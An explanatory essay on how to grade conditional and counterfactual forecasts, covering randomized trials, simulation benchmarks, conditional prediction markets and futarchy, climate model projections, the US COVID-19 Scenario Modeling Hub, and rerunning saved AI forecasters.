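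With the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify its location that accurately for only 12.7% of intersections, so it did have a weak map despite its excellent results on ordinary trips. Their work also shows that a failure on detours can have more than one cause. A forecasting model might likewise misunderstand how subsidies work, or it might understand them but fail to apply that knowledge when asked to assume that an unlikely bill has passed. The conditional forecast would be bad in both cases, but a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

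AI forecasters that learn from resolved questions are somewhat like the shortest-route model, since their training covers only events that occurred. But that training includes many countries, companies and periods, so they may have seen far more variety than a model trained only on efficient taxi trips. The taxi results show that we can't tell from high scores on ordinary questions whether that variety is enough.

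### Randomized trials

Nobody can rerun the real world, but a randomized trial can show what happens to similar groups of people with and without a treatment. Tetlock says a control group removes the need to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and he describes historical what-ifs as imaginary control groups.

Suppose 200 towns apply for an insulation subsidy and a lottery gives it to 100 of them. Before the lottery, a model gives each town an 80% chance of lower energy use with the subsidy and a 20% chance without it. The subsidy has no effect, and energy use falls in about 21 towns in each group. The evaluator can grade both forecasts. The 20% forecast was almost right, and the 80% forecast was too high by about 59 percentage points. The evaluator can also check the predicted effect of the subsidy, which was 60 points, while the trial's estimate would be about zero, give or take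 11 points.

The evaluator should tell the forecaster that a lottery assigns the subsidy. Forecasts of 30% and 20% might be correct if towns chose for themselves whether to take it, but not for a trial, because towns sorted by lottery would have similar energy prices in both groups.

Trials also differ from the random choices a decision maker can use to encourage honest forecasts. A funder who picks one project by lottery learns only how that project turned out, whereas a trial applies each option many times and can measure how often each succeeds.

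Even a large trial doesn't show both branches for any one town. Equal results in the two groups could mean the subsidy made no difference anywhere, or that it helped some towns and hurt as many others. Zhang and colleagues could tell these cases apart in CARLA because they replayed the same scene, but a real town either gets the subsidy in a given year or doesn't.

A trial can test an AI model on real people and institutions, which a game can't. The evaluator must collect the forecasts before the model can read the results, and can only use questions that someone is willing and able to study with random assignment. Governments can assign subsidies to towns at random, but not wars or financial crises. A statewide law might also have different effects from a trial in 100 towns, for example if it raised demand enough to push up the price of insulation.

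### Whether skill in a game carries over

Simulations can cover wars and crises, but skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to the real world. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to hope that people who get good at reasoning in simulated worlds will do better in the real one. He said the ultimate test of FOCUS would be whether participants became better at such reasoning when they returned to real problems. IARPA says the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but the evidence it describes comes from predictions about simulations.

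Some of the features that make simulations useful also make them unrealistic. In a separate programme called Ground Truth, researchers tested social science methods on simulated societies in which the designers already knew what caused what. Naugle, in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, notes that this gave them plenty of data and wide freedom to experiment. Analysts of real societies seldom have either. Freeciv also has fixed rules, and its computer-controlled players are less adaptable than human opponents.

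The best available evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over from simulated to real events comes from comparing models' rankings on ForecastBench-Sim and the real-event benchmark ForecastBench. Across 30 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. It was 0.63 for the shortest Freeciv forecasts and only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. So models that forecast well in the game also tended to forecast real events well, at least when the game forecasts were short-range.

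General ability could explain much of this. Scores on a broad index of AI capabilities correlated at 0.48 with ForecastBench-Sim and 0.68 with ForecastBench. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, among equally capable models, the two benchmarks would correlate at only about 0.16, or about 0.35 for the shortest forecasts. With 30 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

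These comparisons also involve only ordinary questions. They can't show that a model that correctly predicts the effects of 500 gold in Freeciv will do the same for a real subsidy. The taxi models couldn't always transfer their skill from one route to another within the same city, so we need separate evidence that skill transfers from a game to a legislature.

A model that does badly in a game may still give good advice about real policy, even though the real world is more complicated, because it may have learned much more about real governments than about Freeciv's. Tetlock says that anyone applying real-world knowledge to Civilization V has to be very careful, because the game has its own logic. A model could likewise do badly in Freeciv by predicting that a republic in the game will behave like a real one.

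Researchers could test transfer directly by measuring how well models predict the results of edited games, then asking the same models to predict the results of unpublished randomized trials. If the models that did best on the games also did best on the trials, even among models of similar general ability, that would be good evidence of transfer. With 30 models, the study would probably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or higher. Lee and colleagues suggest adding other simulations, such as those of epidemics and social behaviour, which would also help show whether success depends on the rules of one game.

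## Conditional prediction markets in use

Simulations and trials can show what would have happened if events had gone differently, but someone has to build or run them. A conditional prediction market needs only people willing to bet. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and the organisers refund everyone if a stated condition isn't met. If the contract costs 60 cents, traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 60% if the condition is met.

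### How the markets settle

In an example from the Ethereum Foundation (2014), a government uses prediction markets to decide whether to bail out its banks. It opens one market for each choice, with contracts that pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP ten years later. Over two weeks, the average price is $24.94 in the bailout market and $26.20 in the no-bailout market. Traders expect a larger economy without the bailout, so the government lets the banks fail. Traders in the no-bailout market wait ten years to be paid, while the organisers reverse every trade in the bailout market, so its forecast of $24.94 trillion is never tested.

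Forecasting platforms differ in how they handle the half of a conditional pair whose condition is not met. Metaculus, where forecasters submit probabilities and stake no money, leaves that half unscored.

Traders on Manifold use play money. A market's creator can make it conditional by promising to resolve it as "N/A" if the condition fails. According to Manifold's *Market details*, an N/A resolution reverses every transaction, including profits from selling shares. Someone who bought at 30 and sold at 50 has to give back the profit of 20, even if they sold months earlier.

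MetaDAO, a crypto organisation, uses conditional markets to decide which proposals to carry out. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* explains that a trader deposits USDC, a token worth about a dollar, and receives equal numbers of "pass" and "fail" USDC. Suppose the trader deposits 100 USDC and spends all 100 pass-USDC on ten units of pass-META, a claim on MetaDAO's own token. If the proposal passes, the trader can exchange these for ten META, and the fail tokens are destroyed. If it fails, the trader exchanges the unspent fail-USDC for the original 100 USDC. The same deposit can fund trades in both the pass and fail markets.

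The proposal passes if the token's average price is high enough in the pass market compared with the fail market. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, the required gap is 3%.

MetaDAO doesn't grade forecasts against a recorded outcome, even for the option that is chosen. The winning traders own tokens, which are worth whatever someone will pay for them. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* reports that in 2026 a MetaDAO market approved a deal to take a company private. The price in the fail market was an estimate of what the company's token would be worth without the deal, and no later price can confirm it.

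### What a correct trade is worth

In theory, refunds give traders a reason to price contracts honestly even when the condition is unlikely, but they also make accurate pricing less profitable in those cases. Suppose a condition has a 5% chance, and a contract that should cost 50 cents is trading at 40. Someone who buys it expects to make 10 cents if the condition occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected gain is half a cent. The 40 cents is locked up in the meantime, and at 4% interest it would have earned 1.6 cents in a year.

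Correcting a price is worthwhile only if

P(A) × pricing error > interest rate × price × time

where A is the condition. The next table applies this to a 40-cent contract that locks up the money for a year at 4%.

| Chance of the condition | Smallest error worth correcting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 cents |
| 20% | 8 cents |
| 5% | 32 cents |
| 1% | None |

At 1%, the error would have to be $1.60, but a 40-cent contract can't be underpriced by more than 60 cents.

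These figures assume that traders wait a year to learn whether the condition holds. If they find out after two weeks, and only bets whose condition is met stay open for the year, then an error of about 3 cents is worth correcting even at 5%. Traders therefore have much more reason to correct prices in markets on a scheduled decision than in markets on a war or a financial crisis, which may tie up money for years. But someone who buys 1,000 of the underpriced contracts still expects to make less than $5, which won't pay for much research.

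*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing the refunds with four linked contracts, one for each combination of condition and outcome. Dividing the price of "A and B" by the total price of the two contracts that include A gives the conditional probability. In the example above, "A and B" would cost 2 cents when it should cost 2.5. The expected gain is still half a cent, but the trader puts up 2 cents instead of 40. But the trader loses the 2 cents whenever the condition fails, which is 95% of the time.

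There seem to be no published figures on how trading volume or accuracy in conditional markets varies with the probability of the condition, so nobody can say how often such errors go uncorrected in real markets.

A correct trade can also earn nothing because it cancels the market. In an example from *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, someone sets up a market on whether they would be happy with Apple's VR headset, and promises to cancel it if the price convinces them not to buy one. A trader who is sure the market's creator would regret the purchase can push the price down to 10%, but then the creator doesn't buy the headset, the market is cancelled, and the trader makes no profit. Traders who expect the creator to be happy with the headset don't have this problem, so the price tends to be too high.

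### Forecasts conditional on the 2020 election

In 2020, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned conditional forecasts from the forecasting company Hypermind. The forecasts covered five measures of how the United States would be doing at the end of 2022 and 2024, both if Donald Trump won the 2020 election and if he didn't. Forecasters submitted their answers between August and November 2020.

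Trump lost, so only the forecasts conditional on his losing could be scored. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, by an Open Philanthropy staff member, compares the final combined forecasts with the data for 2022. The table below shows its log scores as ratios. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over all the allowed values would get 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Probability given to the true value, relative to an even spread | Gap between the two branches, as a share of the allowed range |
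|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | 7.4 | 7.5% |
| GDP | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| Rank in the World Happiness Report | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Employment among prime-age adults | 0.19 | 0.8% |
| COVID deaths | 0 | 8.8% |

Three of the five forecasts did worse than an even spread of probability would have. Forecasters did worst on COVID deaths, expecting 100,000 to 300,000 when the true figure was about 750,000. Other forecasters at the time made similar mistakes, largely because they didn't anticipate the waves driven by new variants.

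The gaps between the branches were mostly small. The author suggests that this could count against conditional forecasting, or that economic growth may not depend much on who is president. The author leans towards thinking these questions were a poor test, because some pairs on Metaculus show much larger gaps. In one pair, forecasters gave a 37% chance that the US would restrict computing power before 2050 if human-level AI arrived by 2040, and 22% if it didn't. A large gap shows that forecasters see a connection, though they could be wrong about it.

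One proposed rule of thumb is to distrust a gap between two conditional forecasts if it is smaller than the forecasts' usual error. Forecasters expected the US to rank 18.4th for happiness if Trump lost and 19.9th if he won. He lost and the US ranked 15th, so they missed by 3.4 places, more than twice the 1.5-place gap. For COVID deaths, they missed by about 13 times the gap.

This rule is too strict if both forecasts contain the same mistake. New variants would have spread under either president, and underestimating deaths by 500,000 in both forecasts wouldn't change the difference between them. But nobody can check whether the mistake was the same in both, because Trump wasn't in office in 2022.

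### What the condition reveals

Even when two conditional prices are correct, the gap between them may reflect information the condition reveals rather than its effects, as with the insulation bill and energy prices. This matters most for futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to govern with decision markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that such markets can't be trusted to choose the best option.

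One of Dynomight's examples is a company whose chair might fire the chief executive. Replacing the executive would help the company slightly. But the chair is rumoured to hate the executive and to be willing to wreck the company out of spite, and a firing would make that rumour more believable.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rumour is true and the chair is hostile. A hostile chair fires the executive 90% of the time, and an ordinary chair does so 10% of the time. The shares will be worth $100 if the executive stays and $105 if a new one takes over. Either value is $40 lower if the chair is hostile. Half of all firings then come from a hostile chair, so the price conditional on a firing is 105 − 0.5 × 40 = $85. If the executive stays, the chair is almost certainly not hostile, and the price is about $99.50. Firing therefore appears to lower the value of a share by $14.50, although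 it actually raises it by $5 whether or not the chair is hostile.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post that Dynomight credits with making the point in full generality, gives an example about the US presidential election. In it, the outcome voters care about has a 2/7 chance whichever candidate wins, but the conditional prices differ.

Hanson accepts that this can happen. In his own example, also about firing a chief executive, market prices favor the wrong choice. But he says in *Decision Selection Bias* that he designed the example as a worst case and that the problem is rare overall. It arises only when the decision maker knows something that the prices don't reflect, so he recommends letting insiders trade. If traders knew that the chair was hostile, the prices would be $65 with a firing and $60 without, and if they knew the chair wasn't, the prices would be $105 and $100,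 so the gap would be the correct $5 either way.

### When the market makes the choice

If market prices determined the decision, the chair's private motives would not affect it, but Dynomight argues that the prices could still mislead. Suppose there is a market for each of two coins, and the organisers will flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the other market. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads.

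Coin A is slightly better. But if traders expect to find out before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, they should pay almost $1 for a contract on it. If it always lands heads, the price will stay high, the organisers will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse, the organisers won't flip it and everyone will get a refund.

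Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. As Dynomight had predicted, traders at first priced B far above A, but by closing time the prices pointed to the right coin. Dynomight then proposed a version in which, each day, the organisers have a small chance of revealing the truth about coin B and an equal chance of closing the market.

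In this version, a trader who pays x for coin B breaks even when

½ × (0.59 − x) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − x) = 0

The first term covers the market closing before the truth comes out, and the second covers it closing afterwards. The solution is about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for coin A. If the market closes early, the organisers flip the worse coin. It is only one percentage point worse here, but by the same arithmetic coin B would have the higher price even if its chance of being always heads were only 45%.

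In his 2025 reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased and should not be taken at face value. He argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before someone makes the decision. Organisers can avoid this by announcing the decision just before they make it, so that traders don't expect any news in between. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a market before each possible date, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options. A contract on flipping coin B today would then be worth 59 cents, because the organisers would cancel it if they waited for the truth to come out.

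This works if organisers can control when information arrives, which is probably possible for a board meeting but would be harder during a war. Dynomight also asked Hanson whether he was claiming that prices converge to the causal probability. Hanson answered that they converge to whichever estimate wins the most bets, and that decisions should be based on that estimate. He didn't say that estimate would always be the causal probability.

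One of Dynomight's readers argued that the best option might still have the highest price in a conditional market, even if the prices of unlikely options are wrong. Suppose amputating a leg is the best treatment for a cancer only if certain scans come back a particular way, which has a 1% chance of happening. While amputation looks unlikely, traders can safely bid up its price, because they will get a refund unless the scans support it. If the price rose so far that the doctors might amputate without waiting for the scans, traders would start selling. Such prices may be good enough for choosing a treatment, but not for estimating how well a rejected treatment would have worked.

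Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem if the organisers cancel all bets whenever the final price is below some cutoff. As with the failed insulation bill, no payout formula can reward a trader for being right about what would have happened. The proof doesn't cover markets where the organisers sometimes let the bets stand regardless of the price.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

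Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that an organisation would otherwise accept. He expects this to be much cheaper than randomly accepting proposals it would otherwise reject. Random rejection should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

How well this works depends on how predictable the decision is. If traders think a proposal has a 99% chance of acceptance before the random step, about 83% of the chance of rejection comes from that step. The price conditional on rejection then mostly reflects what would happen without the proposal. But if traders think the chance of acceptance is 40%, only about 3% of the chance of rejection comes from the random step, and the price mostly reflects whatever would lead the organisation to reject the proposal on its merits. One of Hanson's readers asked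 whether the market would need to be conditional on the random decision itself.

An earlier scheme of Hanson's sometimes chooses the policy at random. The decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to choose the policy. The relevant prices are conditional on a double one, and because the coin then chooses the policy, they reflect the policies' causal effects. But each policy has only a 1 in 72 chance of being tested this way, so correcting a 10-cent error earns a trader about 0.14 cents on average. Organisers could multiply the payouts to compensate. They could also open many markets and settle only a few, drawn at random, letting traders use the same money in all of them.

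Rare settlement also makes manipulation cheap. Suppose a contractor wants to win a public contract, and the officials awarding it usually follow the market. If the bets on this contractor settle only 0.5% of the time, overpaying by £10,000 to raise the price costs the contractor £50 on average.

### Manipulation in the laboratory

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people exploit such opportunities. Participants traded in two markets, one for each of two urns, and knew whether each urn held 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. In one version, a computer drew a ball from the urn whose market had the higher final price, paid traders according to the ball's colour, and cancelled the other market. Like the trader who steered the company towards solar energy, a participant could sometimes earn more by getting the computer to draw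 from the worse urn.

In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone against an automated market maker, and some of them manipulated prices. In rounds where manipulation was profitable, the combined pricing error across the two markets was about 6 points higher than when the computer drew from both urns. Over all the rounds, the worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both, so most of the mistakes were not caused by manipulation.

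In another version, the computer was more likely, but not certain, to choose the urn with the higher price. In theory, this should have reduced manipulation, but the prices were no better, and the computer chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time. This version used far more randomness than the 5% Hanson proposed, so the result doesn't show that his proposal would fail.

In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, and the researchers found no sign of manipulation. Teschner and colleagues conclude that adding one other trader eliminates it. But the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the first, because the margin of error on the combined pricing error was about 10 points.

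These participants had no stake in which urn the computer chose, apart from their trading profits. A contractor bidding for work has a stake in the decision itself, and Teschner and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on such traders as mixed. Manipulators can also do damage without moving prices. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they stopped trusting the market, even when nobody was manipulating it.

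### What settled markets reveal about cancelled ones

The trick coin shows how a market could have a perfect record and still mislead people about flips that never happened. Suppose organisers repeat the first version of the game 100 times, and coin B trades at 99 cents each time before the truth comes out. They flip it in about 59 of the games, and it lands heads every time. They cancel the market in the other 41, where it would have landed tails. An evaluator who looked only at the settled markets would conclude that 99 cents was almost exactly right.

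Coin B always lands heads when the organisers flip it, so the price was a good forecast of what to expect on learning that they had chosen coin B. But it was a terrible forecast of how the coins they rejected would have landed.

A good record on settled forecasts is better evidence about the cancelled ones when something unrelated to the outcome determines which condition is met. If 200 conditional pairs each depended on a separate coin toss, the settled halves would be a random sample, so their accuracy would be a good guide to that of the cancelled halves. Open Philanthropy's five pairs all depended on the same election, so every forecast of what would happen if Trump won went untested.

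The record also overrepresents markets whose conditions were likely. If a platform runs 1,000 markets with conditions that are 50% likely and 1,000 with conditions that are 5% likely, about 500 of the first group will settle but only 50 of the second. Suppose that, if every market were scored, the average Brier score would be 0.20 in the first group and 0.30 in the second, where traders have less reason to correct mistakes. The platform's published average will be about 0.21, although the average for all 2,000 markets would have been 0.25. Separate scores for likely and unlikely conditions would reveal the difference.

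Random settlement gives direct evidence about markets that organisers would otherwise cancel. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets that its author opened on the results of randomized self-experiments. The author then carried out two of the experiments, on a time-management method and vitamin D. Two results are far too few to judge the markets, and the author calls the calculation behind the title "very bad statistical practice".

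A larger project used a market to choose which of 41 published social science experiments to repeat. The researchers repeated the 12 that traders thought most likely to replicate, the 12 they thought least likely, and two chosen at random from the 17 in between. They increased the payouts for those 17 to compensate for the lower chance of being chosen. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12 and neither of the two chosen at random. The researchers cancelled the other 15 markets, so those two failures are the only direct evidence of how accurate those markets' prices were.

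## Judging scenario projections and expert predictions after the fact

When a prediction market's condition isn't met, the organisers cancel the market. Climate scientists and epidemiologists can't apply that rule to their projections. They publish several scenarios, each with its own assumptions about emissions, vaccination or new variants, and those assumptions never hold exactly, so there would be nothing to score. Researchers in both fields have instead tried to separate errors in a model from errors in the assumptions its users gave it.

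### Old climate models and the emissions that followed

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global warming, made between 1970 and 2001, with observed temperatures up to 2017. A projection passed if uncertainty could explain the gap between its warming trend and the observed one. Ten passed, four had projected too much warming, and three too little.

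A climate model calculates how temperatures respond to greenhouse gases, but its users must first assume how much of those gases people will emit. Some users assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, and RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, explains that even a model with perfect physics would have projected the wrong temperature from that assumption. Some of the carbon dioxide projections were as much as 40 parts per million too high.

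Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is a change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. The formula is

Implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so multiplying the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7 gives the warming that would accompany a doubling. Suppose a model's users assumed that forcing would rise by 2.0 watts per square metre, and the model projected 1°C of warming. Forcing then rose by only 1.5, and temperatures by 0.8°C. The projected warming was 25% too high. But the implied warming for a doubling is 1.85°C in the model and 1.97°C in the real world, so the model slightly underestimated how strongly the climate responds.

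On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed. The table shows how the two tests overlap.

| | Passes on warming per unit of forcing | Fails on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on warming over time | 9 | 1 |
| Fails on warming over time | 5 | 2 |

One of the five projections that improved was the best known, which featured in testimony to the US Congress in 1988. James Hansen and his co-authors described three scenarios and called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because it overestimated methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore only about 21% too high (1.54 ÷ 1.27), which is within the range of uncertainty.

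The correction also showed that J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed temperatures by luck, even though it had too much warming per unit of forcing. Several models from the 1970s left out the time it takes the oceans to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two mistakes partly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at temperatures would have missed both.

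The correction helped less than the rise from 10 passes to 14 suggests. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and a forecast of no warming gets 0. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the correction, though some projections scored much better after it and others much worse. Part of the rise in passes may come from uncertainty about the forcing, which makes it harder to show that a projection was wrong.

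The method also assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which doesn't hold in Hansen's Scenario C, where emissions are cut drastically. Forcing in that scenario stays roughly constant after 2000, but the oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases, so the ratio of warming to forcing is too high. Scenario C therefore failed the test while A and B passed, even though all three came from the same model and a pure test of its physics should give them the same result. So the correction works when the assumed emissions were fairly close to the real ones, but it can't show how accurate the model would have been about a world that had cut emissions sharply.

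### Choosing the pandemic scenarios closest to reality

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four scenarios, over 12 to 52 weeks. Most rounds combined two uncertainties, such as whether vaccination was high or low and how contagious a variant was.

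Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, graded these projections only on the scenarios and weeks closest to reality. They first dropped 79 of 400 projection weeks because a variant the scenarios hadn't anticipated had become dominant nationally. They then compared each scenario's assumptions with later vaccination data and published estimates of how the variants behaved, and kept the closest scenario, or two if the data didn't show which was closer. This left 292 weeks and 31% of all scenario-weeks (one week of one scenario) to grade.

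A 95% interval should contain the true number 95% of the time. In the selected weeks, the hub's combined intervals contained it 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. The median figures for individual teams were only 40% to 42%. To combine the teams' forecasts, the hub left out the highest and lowest probabilities and averaged the rest. This method keeps the intervals wide when the teams disagree, which helps correct for each team's overconfidence.

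Howerton and colleagues largely avoided the forecaster's dilemma because they selected weeks by their conditions, not by the number of cases. But they acknowledge that choosing the best scenario afterwards favours the hub over ordinary forecasters, who can't submit four scenarios.

Dropping weeks also makes the projections look more useful than they were. An unanticipated variant took over in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. A hospital that planned its staffing around the projections still had to cope with the weeks the evaluators left out. A single grade can't serve both a modeller, who wants to know whether the model was right given its assumptions, and the hospital, which also needs to know how long those assumptions are likely to last.

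If the models were well calibrated, the projections from the selected weeks should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a less realistic scenario or a version that included the discarded weeks did better, so the hub's projections were sometimes accurate even though their assumptions were unrealistic.

Realistic assumptions didn't guarantee good projections either, because the scenarios specified only a few conditions and the models could still be wrong about the rest. In two rounds, the scenarios covered the range of estimates for how contagious the Delta variant was, but the hub's projections of the Delta wave were its worst of the pandemic. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

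The evaluators could not check some assumptions. The early scenarios specified how far people would comply with measures such as distancing, but the evaluators found no data detailed enough to test this. They also had no data on how well later variants evaded immunity after the first Omicron wave. In those cases they treated all the competing assumptions as realistic.

They also didn't assess the comparison that matters most for policy, between scenarios with and without an intervention. The hub's projections with and without new booster vaccines directly informed the US decision to recommend boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. The government then offered the boosters, so there are no national figures for an autumn without them. The hub could have accurately projected hospital admissions with boosters and still been badly wrong about how many admissions the boosters prevented.

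### "The conditions weren't met"

Experts often excuse a wrong prediction by saying it would have been right if its conditions had been met. Correcting for emissions is a careful version of that excuse. Hansen's supporters could test it because he had published his assumptions and other scientists had estimated the real forcing. His prediction could have failed that test, as Mitchell's did.

Most experts don't record anything so precise. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) considers predictions of the form "all else equal, this policy might have that result". Outside a laboratory, all else is never equal, so the expert can always point to something that changed. And "might" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance.

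Suppose an expert predicts that an insulation subsidy of £1,000 per home will reduce energy use. The legislature passes a subsidy of £800, the winter is unusually cold and energy use rises. The expert replies that £800 was too little and that nobody could have foreseen the weather. Both points may be fair. But if energy use had fallen, the expert would probably have claimed success without mentioning that the subsidy was £200 short. Nobody can work out what the expert would have predicted for £800 and a cold winter, because the expert gave no rule for adjusting the prediction.

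Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He found that the experts' reasoning about what might have happened tended to be self-serving. Those with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to exaggerate the accuracy of their longer-range forecasts and to resist admitting mistakes.

### "It almost happened"

Experts also defend failed predictions by arguing that the event nearly happened, or that it will happen eventually. Such arguments can be right. A forecaster who gave an event a 60% chance may have been right even if it didn't happen. But it is hard to decide how much credit a near miss deserves.

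In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested how much these arguments could change a grade. They took forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 25 years. They scored the forecasts against what had happened, then scored them again as if certain near misses had occurred. The experts' advantage over non-specialists grew if Iran was assumed to have acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared if a nuclear war was assumed to have happened.

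Suppose, for example, that an expert gave Iran a 40% chance of acquiring the bomb and a non-specialist gave it 20%. Iran didn't acquire it, so their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, and the non-specialist scores better. If the evaluator scores them as if it had, they get 0.36 and 0.64, and the expert scores better. An evaluator could average the two results, weighted by how likely Iran was to get the bomb. The expert then scores better if that probability was above 30%. But the evaluator has to supply that probability, a problem that Dawid's principle avoids.

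Rescoring is still useful as a check. If one forecaster stays ahead under every plausible near miss, complaints about bad luck don't matter much. If the ranking changes with each near miss, we can't tell from the record who was better. Tetlock and his co-authors also propose that opposing camps agree on bets before the event, and that scorecards reward people who honour them. That would stop a losing forecaster from deciding afterwards which near misses should count.

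### Imagining other histories

People who judge near misses also have to imagine how the event could have happened, and this can distort their estimates. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general theory of history, and who preferred firm explanations, were more likely to deny that an outcome they could already explain had nearly turned out differently. So the same expert might insist that a failed prediction almost came true but deny that a successful one almost failed.

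The researchers also asked some experts to imagine the alternatives in detail. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes how this worked with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one were at various points in the crisis. At any given point, the two estimates should add up to 100%, and ordinarily they roughly did. Other participants first considered specific ways the crisis could have escalated, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer, and their totals came to far more than 100%.

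For example, suppose someone gives peace a 70% chance and all the violent endings together 30%. They then think separately about three different routes to war, and give a collision at sea 15%, a misunderstood order 15% and an attack on a spy plane 20%. Each story sounds reasonable, but together they raise the chance of violence to 50%. If the person leaves peace at 70%, the total is 120%.

A detailed account of how something almost happened can make it seem more likely without adding any evidence. Tetlock says imagining several possible futures can have the same effect. An evaluator who asks experts about many branches should check that the probabilities still add up and be suspicious of a branch whose estimated probability rose only because someone described it at length.

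Imagining other ways events could have turned out can reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that one knew the result all along. In an earlier study, Tetlock asked some forecasters to do this before they recalled their original predictions, and they remembered those predictions more accurately than forecasters who hadn't done the exercise. However, imagining alternatives can also make people overestimate how likely those alternatives were.

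### Asking the same model again

Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with the conditions that occurred would be a better test than choosing the closest scenario. If the scenarios assumed that 70% or 80% of people would be vaccinated and the true figure was 76%, a team could enter 76% and compare the new projection with what happened. Neither the climate evaluation nor the pandemic one did this. Hausfather and colleagues instead adjusted published figures, which doesn't require a working model but assumes that warming is proportional to forcing.

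An evaluator with a saved model could also test the excuse about the insulation subsidy by asking the model for a forecast that assumes an £800 subsidy and a cold winter. If it still predicts that energy use would fall, the size of the subsidy and the weather don't explain its error. The same test wouldn't work as well on the human expert, who now knows that energy use rose and can't reliably ignore it.

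The evaluator has to choose the new inputs carefully, because some of them reveal the outcome. Entering the true emissions into a climate model doesn't reveal the temperature. But people stay home when they see infections rising, so entering their movements into an epidemic model could reveal when the wave came. The evaluator should also leave the model's other settings alone. If a team adjusts them to fit the later data, the rerun no longer tests the original forecast.

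Rerunning a model makes it possible to grade forecasts whose conditions nearly occurred, but outside a simulation there is still no outcome for conditions that didn't occur. The remaining option is to trust forecasters about those conditions if they did well on what did happen. Tetlock raised this possibility about the invasion of Iraq. If some forecasters had correctly predicted the sectarian conflict that followed, should we also trust their predictions of what would have happened without an invasion? He thought their record would be some reason to. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that it depends on how similar the questions are. Someone who correctly predicted the American decision to invade might know little about Iraq, but someone who was right about one question in Iraqi politics would probably be right about another. That is plausible, though the taxi models' trouble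 with detours is a reason for caution.

An AI forecaster can leave either a written answer or a model that can be rerun. If a company keeps only the written answer, an evaluator is in much the same position as with an expert's verbal claim. To make a rerun possible, the company has to preserve the exact version of the model, its instructions, its search tools and the pages it could read at the time. A newer version with the same name may have been trained on data that includes the outcome, and a live web search could find it.

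The wording of the new question can also leak the answer. Telling the model that the legislature renewed the subsidy "after a successful first year" reveals how energy use changed. It also helps to repeat the original question several times before changing any conditions, because a model's answers can vary between sessions and the evaluator might mistake that variation for an effect of the missing £200.
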